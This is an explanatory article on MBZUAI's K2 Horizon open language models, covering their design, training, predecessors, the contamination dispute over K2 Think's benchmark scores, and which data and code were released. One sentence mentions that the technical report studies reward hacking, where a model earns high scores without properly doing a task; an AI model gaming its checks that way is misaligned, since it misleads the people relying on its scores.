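# K2 Horizon: the six fully open language models of MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models

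## What is K2 Horizon?

K2 Horizon is a family of six language models, which are AI systems that take in text and produce text. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, released it on 3 September 2026. The models range from roughly 0.9 billion to roughly 375 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. IFM designed the family mainly for agentic tasks, which take many steps and require tools such as a terminal, a search engine or a code editor.

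In its launch statement, MBZUAI (2026) announced that every model would come with its weights (the files that hold the parameters), code, training data and method. A model released with all of these is fully open. People can download and run an open-weight model, the more common kind, without learning much about how its developer made it. Eric Xing, the founder of IFM and president of the university, told Reuters that the goal was "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like", as The Express Tribune reported in *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). The day after the launch, however, the main training datasets were not yet public, and IFM's page for *K2-Horizon-32B-FP8* carried the label "Stage1" and a note that the final version was still to come.

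The models and code have carried the Apache 2.0 licence from the start. This standard licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material, including commercially, as long as they keep the legal notices. Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, an article on the German site KIberblick, checked the models' download pages instead of relying on the press release and found Apache 2.0 on all six. The check was useful because some developers announce an "open" model and then attach their own restrictive terms. The datasets are also under Apache 2.0, except for the web text collection, TxT360-v2, whose Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0) requires users to credit the source.

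IFM published the technical report, K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), on 16 November 2026, more than two months after it released the models. The report covers the models' design, data, training and testing. The family succeeds a single model, K2-V2, which the same team described in *K2-V2* (2025).

K2 Horizon is easy to confuse with Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, a separate line of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. IFM trained K2 Horizon from scratch. According to the K2 Team, Kimi K3 was one of the teacher models in the last part of training, where it generated tasks and worked examples for K2 Horizon to learn from.

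### Tokens, parameters and context length

A language model processes text as tokens, units that are usually a word or part of one. The 7B model, the third smallest in the family, has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. A program called a tokenizer splits every text into tokens from this vocabulary. It divides long numbers into groups of at most three digits, so a seven-digit number takes at least three tokens.

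The 7B model has a table, called the input embedding, with a row of 4,096 numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The model looks up a token's row and passes it through 36 layers. Each layer consists mainly of an attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, a second table, called the output projection, turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software running the model uses these scores to pick one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. The parameters are all the numbers in the two tables and in the layers between them.

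Context length is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle at once, including the user's request, any documents, the results of tool calls and the model's own output. For the 7B it is 524,288 tokens, or 512K (K here means 1,024). Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, estimates in *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* that a window of that size holds about 786 A4 pages in 12-point type.

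The maximum is a poor guide to everyday use, however. Long texts take up a lot of memory, and IFM's model page, *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF*, gives a sample command for starting the 7B that limits the context to 131,072 tokens, a quarter of the full window. Accuracy also falls as texts get longer. Partway through training, the K2 Team ran the 7B on RULER, a set of tests that includes finding facts hidden in long texts. Its average accuracy was 95.5% on texts of 4K tokens and 76.9% on texts of 128K.

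### Dense models and mixtures of experts

Four of the six models (the 0.9B, 3.7B, 7B and 32B) are dense, meaning they use all their layers' parameters for every token. The other two are mixtures of experts (MoE), a design that lets a model grow without a proportional increase in compute per token.

The first three layers of the flagship 375B model are ordinary dense layers. Each of the other 58 contains 192 small feed-forward networks, called "experts", and one more that processes every token. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to eight of them. Processing a token therefore uses only about 23.6 billion of the 376 billion parameters in the layers, or 6%. These are called the active parameters, and the model's full name, 375B-A23B, gives both counts.

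The total parameter count determines how much memory a model needs, while the active count largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires. The flagship's weights take up 758 GB, compared with 70 GB for the dense 32B, but it uses about a quarter fewer parameters per token. The 36B-A4B also applies expert routing to one part of the attention mechanism, a design that IFM calls Mixture-of-Value Attention (MoVA).

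### Training stages, checkpoints and benchmarks

Training has three stages. The first and by far the largest is pre-training, in which the 7B learned to predict the next token of text from the web, computer code, mathematics, scientific papers and other sources. Much of this was synthetic data, which is text written by other models. At each step, the training software gave the model 2,432 sequences of 8,192 tokens, compared its predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjusted the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After 1.1 million steps, the model had processed 21.9 trillion tokens.

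Mid-training continued the same exercise on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. During this stage, IFM lengthened the context from 32K tokens to 128K and then 512K, and added long documents, reasoning and trajectories (full records of a model working through a task).

Post-training used two methods to shape how the model carries out requests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic check scores the outcome, and training favours whatever led to a high score. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates finished examples, which totalled about 250 billion tokens for the 7B. IFM added a short final round for the 7B and the 3.7B because small models trained heavily on long tasks tend to get stuck repeating themselves.

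During training, the software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. In pre-training it saved one about every 250 steps and permanently kept roughly one per 5,000 steps. Engineers need checkpoints to resume after a hardware failure or to go back when training goes wrong. Outside researchers can test a published series of intermediate checkpoints one after another to see when an ability appeared. The K2 Team lists 70 checkpoints for the 7B and 380 for the whole family.

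Developers compare finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of real faults in software projects, and the score is the share that a model repairs. At launch, IFM reported a score of 70.6% for the 7B, against 50.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each score applies to one checkpoint under one test procedure. In the technical report, for example, the 3.7B and 7B results on two benchmarks come from checkpoints made after the round of training against repetition, while their other results come from earlier checkpoints. Cornelißen pointed out the day after the launch that every score published by then came from IFM itself.

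### The six models

The parameter and token counts below come from the K2 Team. The total parameter counts include the two vocabulary tables, but the active parameter counts do not. The training token counts combine pre-training and mid-training.

| Model | Type | Total parameters | Active parameters per token | Context length (tokens) | Training tokens | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
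| 0.9B | Dense | 1.08 billion | 0.88 billion | 131,072 | 5.0 + 0.6 trillion | Phones, watches, glasses and other devices with little memory |
| 3.7B | Dense | 5.06 billion | 3.78 billion | 524,288 | 21.9 + 1.9 trillion | Assistants and coding tools on consumer hardware; fine-tuning |
| 7B | Dense | 9.00 billion | 6.95 billion | 524,288 | 21.9 + 1.9 trillion | As for the 3.7B, with more capability |
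| 32B | Dense | 34.8 billion | 32.2 billion | 524,288 | 21.9 + 1.9 trillion | Technical and agentic assistants on an organisation's own machines |
| 36B-A4B | MoE with MoVA | 37.4 billion | 4.7 billion | 524,288 | 21.9 + 1.9 trillion | As for the 32B, with less computation per token |
| 375B-A23B | MoE | 379.2 billion | 23.6 billion | 524,288 | 15.1 + 1.9 trillion | Servers with several GPUs, for demanding work in companies |

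At launch, MBZUAI said the 0.9B model was intended for watches and glasses and the 7B was small enough for a phone. In its November report, the K2 Team more cautiously described the 0.9B as a model for phones and the 3.7B and 7B as models for consumer hardware in general.

The 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models were all trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe, so researchers can compare them with few other differences. The flagship, though the largest model, was pre-trained on less text: 15.1 trillion tokens, in two phases with different data mixtures. The 0.9B was trained on about 5 trillion tokens with its own schedule. It also has a shorter context window than the other models, because a longer one would have needed more memory than its target devices can spare.

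### Why the names and the counts differ

The 7B model has nine billion parameters. Its name refers only to the 6.95 billion in the layers between the input and output vocabulary tables, which the K2 Team calls the backbone, so IFM describes it as a "7B-core" model. The other two billion are in the two tables, which are separate and each hold 4,096 numbers for each of 250,624 tokens, or 1.03 billion parameters.

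The same two ways of counting produce different figures for the flagship. Its backbone has 376.1 billion parameters and its tables have 3.1 billion, for a total of 379.2 billion. The K2 Team leaves the tables out of its count of active parameters and gives 23.6 billion, whereas *IFM/K2-Horizon-375B*, from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, includes them and gives 26.67 billion. Both figures are valid, but the actual amount of arithmetic lies between them, because for each token the model reads only one row of the input table but multiplies by the whole output table.

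The tables make up less than 1% of the flagship's parameters and a quarter of the 3.7B's. With the same vocabulary, the 0.9B's tables would have had about 0.77 billion parameters, nearly as many as the 0.88 billion in its backbone. IFM gave that model a smaller vocabulary of 64,256 tokens, which reduces the tables to 0.2 billion parameters. The smaller vocabulary also splits the same text into more tokens, so the 0.9B's context window holds less text than it would with the larger vocabulary.

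The names are approximate even for the backbone, and the K2 Team calls them "nominal size classes". The 36B-A4B has 4.67 billion active parameters, or 5.95 billion by vLLM's count, the latter nearly 50% more than the 4 billion its name implies. The total parameter count is a safer guide to storage than the name. At two bytes per parameter, the 7B is an 18 GB download rather than the 14 GB its name suggests.

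The sizes in the models' names matter most when readers compare different developers' models on a benchmark. By the K2 Team's count, Qwen3.5-9B has a backbone of 7.4 billion parameters, close to the 6.9 billion of K2 Horizon's 7B, although the names suggest a wider gap. The smallest models differ more than their names suggest. K2 Horizon's 0.9B has a backbone of 0.88 billion parameters, almost 50% more than the 0.60 billion of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model the K2 Team compares it with.

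## Who built it, and which models came before?

IFM was fifteen months old when it released K2 Horizon, but its line of open models began in December 2023, when a research project called LLM360 published two small ones. Most of K2 Horizon's methods can be traced to earlier models in that line, and so can outsiders' caution about IFM's benchmark scores.

### IFM and its partners

MBZUAI launched IFM on 22 May 2025 at an event in Mountain View, California. A new lab in nearby Sunnyvale joined two that the university had already announced, in Paris and Abu Dhabi (MBZUAI, 2025). K2 Horizon's technical report lists Hector Liu, who directs the Silicon Valley lab, and Eric Xing, IFM's founder, as contact authors.

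Many of the staff came from LLM360, a collaboration between MBZUAI, several American universities and Petuum, an AI company that Xing founded. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists six Petuum employees among its 25 authors, including Liu under his formal first name, Zhengzhong. At least three of the six later worked on K2 Think under IFM's name. LLM360 now exists mainly as a label and as the definition of open source that K2 Horizon follows. Its page on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models, directs visitors to IFM's page.

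Two companies helped launch the K2 Think models. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, announced both versions jointly with IFM. Cerebras, a Californian maker of unusually large AI chips, joined the second announcement, and its machines ran the public K2 Think service at about 2,000 tokens per second. Cerebras has a strong commercial interest in the relationship, since MBZUAI accounted for 62% of its 2025 revenue and G42 for another 24%, as EnterpriseAM reported from the company's share prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* puts total revenue for that year at $510 million, so MBZUAI's part was about $316 million. IFM nevertheless trained both K2-V2 and K2 Horizon on NVIDIA chips.

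Besides K2, IFM builds PAN, a world model (a system that predicts how an environment will change in response to actions). According to an MBZUAI press release (2026), the institute's engineers also contributed to language models for Arabic (Jais), Hindi (Nanda) and Kazakh (Sherkala). Arabic data from Jais made up about 2% of K2-V2's pre-training mix.

The table lists the models that led to K2 Horizon.

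| Model | Released | Parameters | Starting point | What the developers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber and CrystalCoder | December 2023 | 7 billion each | From scratch | Weights, code, data in training order, checkpoints |
| K2-65B | May 2024 | 65 billion | From scratch | Weights, code, data in training order, logs, 140 checkpoints |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B | Weights and code; post-training used public datasets |
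| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | From scratch | Weights, data, training history |
| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | 70 billion | K2-V2 | As for K2-V2, plus the reinforcement learning data and code |

K2-65B came with its training data in 2024. The first K2 Think followed sixteen months later, but it was built on a base model whose training data Alibaba had not released. Progress towards full transparency from K2 through K2 Think to the present family was therefore less steady than MBZUAI described at the launch of K2 Horizon.

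### LLM360 and the first K2

Amber was a general English model, and CrystalCoder was for programming. *LLM360* (2023) published both with their pre-training code, settings, intermediate checkpoints and exact sequence of training data. It also included the optimizer states, the running statistics that training software needs to resume properly from a checkpoint. *Crystal* (2024), a later paper on CrystalCoder, promised the same for every LLM360 model and added data preparation scripts and safety test scores.

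LLM360 tried to keep that promise at nearly ten times the size with K2-65B, which its developers also called K2 Diamond. It was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues report that it matched Meta's Llama 2 70B on standard benchmarks with about 35% less computation. They divided the published training data into chunks that correspond to checkpoints, so researchers can see which data the model was trained on between one saved copy and the next.

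The size of the checkpoints made this harder, as each took up more than 100 GB. When the paper came out, LLM360 had uploaded only 120 of the 360 it saved in the first training stage. In a Hugging Face thread, *Stage 2 Dataset Table Looks Incorrect, Copied from K2-Chat*, a user also reported finding no data files for the second stage. The data labels stopped at 359, while the checkpoint labels ran to 380.

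Two things from K2-65B mattered later, an interest in loss spikes and a text collection called TxT360. Loss spikes are sudden jumps in a model's prediction error during training, and K2-65B had two serious ones. Each time, LLM360 let the damaged run continue for a few steps before restarting from an earlier checkpoint, and it published the results for others to study. The team built TxT360 alongside the model. It combines 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with 14 curated sources such as scientific papers and court opinions, and keeps only one copy of each document. K2-65B's own training data came from older collections made by other groups, so K2-V2 was the first model in the line to use TxT360.

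### K2 Think

In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) had the narrower aim of finding out how far post-training could improve an ordinary base model's mathematical reasoning. They built K2 Think by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on long worked solutions, then applying reinforcement learning with Guru, their own set of nearly 92,000 problems whose answers software can check.

In the finished system, a separate language model first read the question and wrote a short plan. K2 Think then produced three answers, and another model compared them in pairs and kept the best.

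Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, by nearly 40% when it started from the raw base model, but by only 5% when it started from the fine-tuned one. They suspect that heavy fine-tuning leaves a model less able to explore other ways of solving a problem. They also tried to save computation by limiting answers to 16,000 tokens and then raising the limit to 32,000, but the model never returned to its initial performance. K2 Horizon's flagship was trained in the opposite order, with reinforcement learning first and fine-tuning last, which fits the AIME result.

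### The dispute over K2 Think's scores

MBZUAI (2025) announced on 9 September that K2 Think outperformed flagship reasoning models 20 times its size. Later that month, researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab rejected the claim in a post titled *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*, which made four main complaints.

The most serious criticism was that test questions had been in the training data, a problem known as contamination. The Zurich group used text matching to find at least 87 of the 173 questions from Omni-MATH-HARD, the largest of the four mathematics tests, in K2 Think's training data. They reported a similar overlap for the programming test. Text matching cannot show how many points the model gained this way, but a test is a poor measure of reasoning if the model has trained on half of its questions.

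They also objected that IFM had compared a whole system, which used a planner and chose among three answers, with rival models that answered once and without help. They complained that the rivals had not run at their best, since OpenAI's GPT-OSS ran at medium reasoning effort when a high setting was available, and the Qwen3 models were not the latest versions. Finally, the headline average counted every question equally, so Omni-MATH-HARD, with 173 of the 263 questions, determined about two thirds of it.

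The K2 Think paper reports the model's scores with and without its helpers, so readers can check two of these complaints. The first column below weights the four mathematics tests by number of questions, as IFM did, and the second weights them equally.

| System | Average by question (%) | Average by test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Think with planner and best of three | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| K2 Think model alone | 63.6 | 71.8 |
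| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.2 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | 64.4 | 77.8 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 65.8 | 74.0 |

On its own, the model scores below both of the larger rivals and below NVIDIA's Nemotron, which is the same size. Even the full system scores below GPT-OSS and DeepSeek when the four tests are weighted equally. So even before any correction for contamination, the claim of beating much larger models depended on the helpers and the weighting. Readers can check this because Cheng and colleagues disclosed the helpers and published the unaided scores. But the paper contains a careless error in its discussion of programming. In the text, K2 Think beats GPT-OSS 20B by 63.97 to 42.20, but the results table lists 73.22 for GPT-OSS 20B. The 42.20 is a Qwen model's score.

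IFM does not appear to have replied publicly. In July 2026, the model's download page, IFM's *K2 Think*, still listed the full system's scores under "pass@1", the usual term for a single unaided attempt. People who download the weights get the model without the planner or the judge, so they will probably get the lower scores.

The later releases addressed the critics' concerns, whether or not the critics prompted the changes. For K2-V2's mathematics data, the K2 Team used only the training portions of datasets that also have test portions. IFM then removed test questions from Guru before training K2 Think V2, and had Artificial Analysis test the model. K2 Horizon's technical report has a section on removing benchmark questions from the pre-training data and another on reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without properly doing the task.

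### What K2-V2 passed on

K2-V2 ended the dependence on Qwen. It is a dense model with 70 billion parameters, pre-trained on about 12 trillion tokens. K2 Horizon took more from K2-V2 than from any other model.

The main thing K2 Horizon inherited from K2-V2 was data. Its web dataset, TxT360-v2, is the successor to TxT360, whose web portion gave K2-V2 about 3.5 trillion words of English. Because TxT360 holds one copy of each document, the K2-V2 team could decide how often to repeat each one. They used the number of copies originally found on the web as a sign of quality, so a page with two to five copies got a weight of 3 and one with more than a thousand got a weight of 10. The approach to synthetic data changed, however. The *K2-V2* report recommends staying close to natural text in pre-training, and question-and-answer text written by a model made up only about 16% of K2-V2's mix. K2 Horizon's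 pre-training data includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

K2-V2 also introduced reasoning during mid-training instead of leaving it to fine-tuning. The team collected over 250 million mathematics problems and had existing open models write out solutions with their full reasoning. They added demonstrations of more than 100 styles of thinking, from detective-like inference to arguments between an attacking and a defending team. Before any post-training, K2-V2 solved nearly half the problems in AIME 2025 with only a simple prompt asking for reasoning. Too much of this material weakened the model on ordinary tests, so the team had to balance it against web text. K2 Horizon keeps the approach and adds trajectories of agentic tasks.

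The K2 Team pre-trained K2-V2 with Megatron Core, a library from NVIDIA, and wrote its own training software only for mid-training. The team later identified that software as xLLM. For K2 Horizon, they extended xLLM to pre-training, added support for mixture-of-experts models, and published the code.

K2-V2 also supplied a way to count loss spikes. A fixed threshold works badly for this because the loss falls throughout training, so a value that is normal in the first week would be alarming in the last. The team instead compared each step with its recent past:

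$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$, and $m_t$ is the median loss over a preceding window that covers 1% of the run. $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of the losses in that window from their running median, and the constant 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The score measures how far the loss is above its recent level in units of typical fluctuation, and anything above 5 counts as a spike. The team also applied the test to stretches of training it had abandoned and rerun from a checkpoint. Without those, a run that crashed often would look stable, because the finished model's history contains only the successful attempts.

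During training, the team used a simpler alarm that restarts the run when the loss stays above one limit for a whole window of steps and passes a second, higher limit within that window. The *K2-V2* report explains that narrow spikes tend to correct themselves, while wide ones sometimes damage the model's later performance. K2 Horizon uses the same kind of alarm with new limits.

K2-V2's learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters, declined gradually over the run. When it fell below 1% of its peak, the model seemed to stop learning, so the team had to hold the rate at 1%. Because of this, the team kept the full learning rate to the end of pre-training for five of the six K2 Horizon models, then averaged several late checkpoints to get the benefit of a decline.

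### K2 Think V2

IFM released K2 Think V2 on 27 January 2026. To make it, IFM applied the earlier reinforcement learning recipe to the instruction-tuned version of K2-V2, for about 200 steps with answers of up to 32,000 tokens and 50 more with answers of up to 64,000. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls the model "fully sovereign" and says it used only data that IFM had curated. IFM did not produce all the data itself, however. Some of the science questions came from NVIDIA's Nemotron dataset, and a model from the French company Mistral had written K2-V2's synthetic questions and answers.

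Artificial Analysis found a four-point improvement over K2-V2 on its overall index. The hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted it did not know, fell from 89% to 52%. The score for reasoning over long documents rose from 33% to 53%. These gains are easier to trust than the 2025 results because an outside company measured them. However, the model still guesses wrongly about half the time when it does not know the answer, so its answers need checking.

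MBZUAI also reported progress on safety. The first K2 Think had scored only 0.47 out of 1 on a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, and the new version refused 89.5% of requests to write exploits. It did worse on the group of tests covering privacy and physical safety, where 83% of its responses were safe. MBZUAI rated the risk in that group as critical.

K2 Think V2 was still a model for answering hard questions. IFM had not yet tuned it to use tools for agentic tasks, but said this was the next priority.

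## Which parts have been published, and when?

IFM published weights for all six K2 Horizon models on 3 September 2026, although the 32B was still a preliminary version. Most of the checkpoints, data and code followed over the next ten weeks, and the technical report of 16 November lists them. IFM left out part of the pre-training text. For mid-training and post-training, it published the programs that generate the data instead of the data itself.

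### The launch statement and the model pages

In its launch statement, MBZUAI presented everything as available at once. Hector Liu added that developers could "verify every claim we make along the way". The Express Tribune ran the Reuters story that day under a headline that implied the training data and code had already been released.

IFM was more cautious on some of the models' own Hugging Face pages. On the flagship's page, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, IFM offered the final checkpoint and wrote that "intermediate checkpoints, along with the data and the training code, will be released". The same sentence appears on the page for *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*. The preliminary 32B that IFM had posted came from the first of two final training stages, so the scores on its page were also for an unfinished model.

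On the 7B's page, however, IFM wrote that the intermediate checkpoints, training data and training code were already public. When Cornelißen tested this on 4 September, the model pages linked to two data repositories, K2-Horizon-Pretrain-Data and K2-Horizon-Midtrain-Data, but both returned HTTP error 401, which means the server refuses access without authorisation. Neither was among the 17 datasets that IFM then listed publicly. The statement about the data was therefore premature. The statement about the checkpoints may have been correct, since the page listed version labels for several training stages.

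Cornelißen concluded that this was not fraud and that IFM had only announced more than it had yet delivered. That is a fair reading of the flagship's page, where IFM was open about the delay, but it is generous about the launch statement, which described the data and code in the present tense, as if they were already available.

In its launch blog post, IFM promised "training data or detailed data-construction recipes", a qualification missing from the press release. It also promised to explain how it had built and mixed any data that it could not redistribute. For the later training stages, IFM eventually provided recipes rather than the data.

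### When each part appeared

| Part | 3–4 September | By 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | All six, with the 32B in a preliminary version | Final weights for all six |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Announced as public for the 7B; promised for the 32B, 36B-A4B and 375B | 380 across the family |
| Pre-training data | Linked repository not accessible | Five datasets |
| Mid-training and post-training data | Linked mid-training repository not accessible | Programs for generating it |
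| Training code | Announced as public for the 7B; promised for the 32B, 36B-A4B and 375B | xLLM, RL360 and related repositories |
| Evaluation code | Selected scripts | Eval360 |
| Smaller or converted versions | Several, including the 375B and 32B in FP8 and the 7B in GGUF | 23 |
| Training logs | Promised | 58 runs |

For most of these parts, the two columns give the earliest and latest possible publication dates. A Hugging Face or GitHub repository's history shows when a developer uploaded each file, but developers often upload files to a private repository and make it public later, so an upload date can be earlier than the publication date.

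The training framework, xLLM, has a closer date. The K2 Team describes it as open-sourced "alongside this report", which puts its release in mid-November.

Some of the dataset pages were online in September. On launch day, the page for IFM's *SFT-Reasoning* had a description, a licence and a planned file layout, but Hugging Face could not detect any data files. The page also listed all five datasets under their present names, which differ from those in the links Cornelißen tried. Another of the five, *Pretrain-Behaviors*, displayed sample texts when its monthly download count was only seven, so IFM probably began uploading it early.

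Some of the evaluation code came out with Uno, the add-on for faster text generation. By 4 September, IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-Uno* (2026) included the add-on for the 7B model and some test scripts, with a note that the full evaluation suite would follow soon. Eval360 is in the November list.

### The November inventory

The technical report begins with an inventory that links to each published item. The table below gives the part that differs by model.

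| Model | Final weights | Checkpoints | Logged runs | Other versions | Uno |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375B-A23B | 758 GB | 68 | 8 | FP8, NVFP4 | No |
| 36B-A4B | 75 GB | 69 | 7 | FP8, GGUF, MLX | No |
| 32B | 70 GB | 69 | 7 | FP8, NVFP4, GGUF | No |
| 7B | 18 GB | 70 | 14 | FP8, GGUF, MLX | Yes |
| 3.7B | 10 GB | 68 | 11 | GGUF, MLX | No |
| 0.9B | 2.2 GB | 36 | 11 | GGUF, MLX | Yes |
| Total | 933 GB | 380 | 58 | 23 | 2 |

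The "other versions" are mostly quantized builds, which store parameters in fewer bits to save memory. FP8 and NVFP4 are 8-bit and 4-bit formats for data-centre chips. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and MLX is for Apple machines. The count matches the K2 Team's total of 23 if each GGUF set of six versions counts as one build and each MLX version counts separately. Four of the MLX versions keep the full 16 bits, so they are converted but not strictly quantized.

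The logs record measurements, such as the loss, throughout each run. The K2 Team used them to work out how long each training stage took. Anyone can open them on a public site hosted by the cloud company CoreWeave.

The headline figure for code is 17 repositories, but the accompanying table names 18. The headline figure may leave out llama.cpp, which IFM adapted from an existing project. Of the 18, three are for training (xLLM and two companions), two are for post-training (including RL360, for reinforcement learning), and three are for evaluating and running the models. The other ten are for data, with two for pre-training and eight for the later stages.

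The 380 checkpoints would fill about 64 TB if each is as large as its model's final weights, with the flagship's alone taking up more than 50 TB. The published checkpoints are only a sample of those IFM saved. At one permanent copy per 5,000 steps, IFM would have kept about 220 from the 7B's pre-training, but it published only 70 for that model, including those from mid-training and post-training. The published checkpoints from the 7B's pre-training are therefore at least 15,700 steps apart on average, an interval in which the model processed more than 300 billion tokens. That spacing is close enough to follow the gradual growth of an ability, but too coarse to study a sudden change in the loss.

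The inventory does not list optimizer states, although LLM360 published them with Amber and CrystalCoder in 2023. Without them, a researcher can test or fine-tune a K2 Horizon checkpoint but cannot resume the original training run exactly from that point.

### How to load one checkpoint

All the checkpoints of a model are in one Hugging Face repository, as versions that the site calls revisions. Each has a short label, or tag. To load one, the user adds the tag to the ordinary loading command in Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library:

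```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

repo = "IFM/K2-Horizon-7B"
tag = "base_final"

tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(
    repo, revision=tag, trust_remote_code=True
)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    repo, revision=tag, device_map="auto",
    dtype="bfloat16", trust_remote_code=True
)
```

The setting `trust_remote_code=True` allows the library to run Python code from IFM's repository. Replacing `base_final` with another tag loads a different checkpoint, and the inventory in the technical report links to every checkpoint. The tag `base_final` and tags of the form `mid_*_final` mark the ends of training stages. The 7B's mid-training started from an average of four late checkpoints rather than from the last pre-training checkpoint, which matters for studies of the step between the two stages.

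Without a tag, the command loads the default version, `main`, which IFM can change at any time. For work that others need to repeat, a commit hash is safer than a tag, because a developer can move a tag, while a hash is a long identifier that always refers to the same files. *K2 Horizon*, a guide from the makers of SGLang, another program for running language models, specifies a hash for each of the six models. Its hash for the 7B begins with 85d46bba, while the one on IFM's page in early September began with 69ada542. The weights may be identical in both versions, since even a correction to the description creates a new hash, but two people reporting results for "the 7B" could be using different files.

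### The five datasets and their licences

| Dataset | Contents | Subsets | Size | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxT360-v2 | Web text, questions and answers | 3 | 5.29 TB | CC BY 4.0 |
| Math-Reasoning | Mathematical solutions, rewritten texts and dialogues | 5 | 4.46 TB | Apache 2.0 |
| Code-Reasoning | Reasoning about code, programming tasks | 7 | 3.28 TB | Apache 2.0 |
| SFT-Reasoning | Instruction following, texts in the style of fine-tuning examples | 2 | 0.16 TB | Apache 2.0 |
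| Pretrain-Behaviors | Reasoning, planning, games, rewritten texts | 7 | 8.37 TB | Apache 2.0 |

Together they come to 21.6 TB. Readers can't tell from that size what share of the 22 trillion training tokens IFM has published, because the files are in Parquet, a format that normally compresses its contents, and a training run can use one dataset several times and only part of another. Readers can look at the text without downloading it all, because Hugging Face's data library can stream one subset record by record.

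The name SFT-Reasoning is misleading. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, and IFM's page describes the dataset as prepared for that purpose, but the K2 Team's technical report lists it as pre-training data, and one of its two subsets is called "3efforts-pretrain". IFM fine-tuned the 7B on a different dataset.

The licence on TxT360-v2 also allows commercial use, but it covers only the publisher's own rights, so the owners of the original web pages could still object to some uses. IFM warns on the dataset pages that the text can contain errors, sensitive topics and unsafe content, and leaves any further filtering to the user.

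### What IFM did not publish

IFM also trained the models on public collections that it does not redistribute: NVIDIA's Nemotron and two sets of program code, RefineCode and Stack-Edu. Readers can get these from the original publishers, but they have to find the version IFM used and repeat its filtering, and the result may not match exactly. Stack-Edu is especially difficult to reconstruct because it consists of identifiers for files in Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. Users must fetch the files themselves, and they can't retrieve any that the archive has since removed.

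IFM does not redistribute the multilingual data either, so someone who finds a model surprisingly good or bad at German cannot look up which German text, if any, it learned from. In early September, Cornelißen found that the model pages listed only English, except for the 0.9B's page, which also listed Chinese.

The largest gap is the mid-training and post-training data, which for the flagship comes to 1.9 trillion tokens of mid-training text and 330 billion tokens of fine-tuning data. The links on the September model pages suggest that IFM planned to publish a mid-training dataset. By November, it offered the eight repositories of data-generating code instead. In its summary of the release, the K2 Team accordingly promises "pre-training data", a narrower term than the launch statement's "training data".

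A research group can use these programs to study IFM's method. It can also produce similar data if it has access to the teacher models the programs use and enough computing power to run them. It cannot recover the same text, because the teachers' output is normally partly random and a second run produces different tasks and solutions.

The unpublished data limits what outsiders can check. In 2025, the Zurich researchers could search K2 Think's training data for benchmark questions because its post-training datasets were public. They could repeat the search on K2 Horizon's five published datasets, but not on the data from the later stages, which most resembles the agentic benchmarks. K2 Think V2 was more open in this respect because IFM published its reinforcement learning data. Whether K2 Horizon still counts as "fully open" with these gaps depends on the definition.

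The published K2 Horizon datasets are not in training order, unlike the data for Amber and K2-65B. IFM divided them into files by source and may replace those files when it updates a source. To recover the exact pre-training sequence, a reader would have to choose a specific version of the datasets and reconstruct the order from the mixing proportions and the training code. Two reconstructions would cover four of the models, because the 3.7B received the same batch as the 36B-A4B at every step, and the 7B received the same batch as the 32B.

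## Is it the largest fully open model?

At launch, MBZUAI called K2 Horizon "the largest fully open model release in AI history". Three months earlier, NVIDIA had released a larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, along with much of its training data. So the claim can be true only under a definition of "fully open" that K2 Horizon meets and Nemotron 3 Ultra does not. Several organisations have published definitions, which differ mainly on training data.

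### The competing definitions

The loosest standard, open weights, requires only that people can download the final parameters.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that approves open-source software licences, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for preparing data, training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Developers may withhold data they cannot legally share, but they must describe it and list where others can get any data that is public or for sale. When the OSI tested its definition on existing models, LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder passed.

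The Model Openness Framework, which researchers working with the Linux Foundation published in 2024, sorts releases into three classes. Class III covers the final weights, the architecture and documentation. Class II adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Class I, "open science", also requires the training datasets, the code that processed them, intermediate checkpoints and a research paper.

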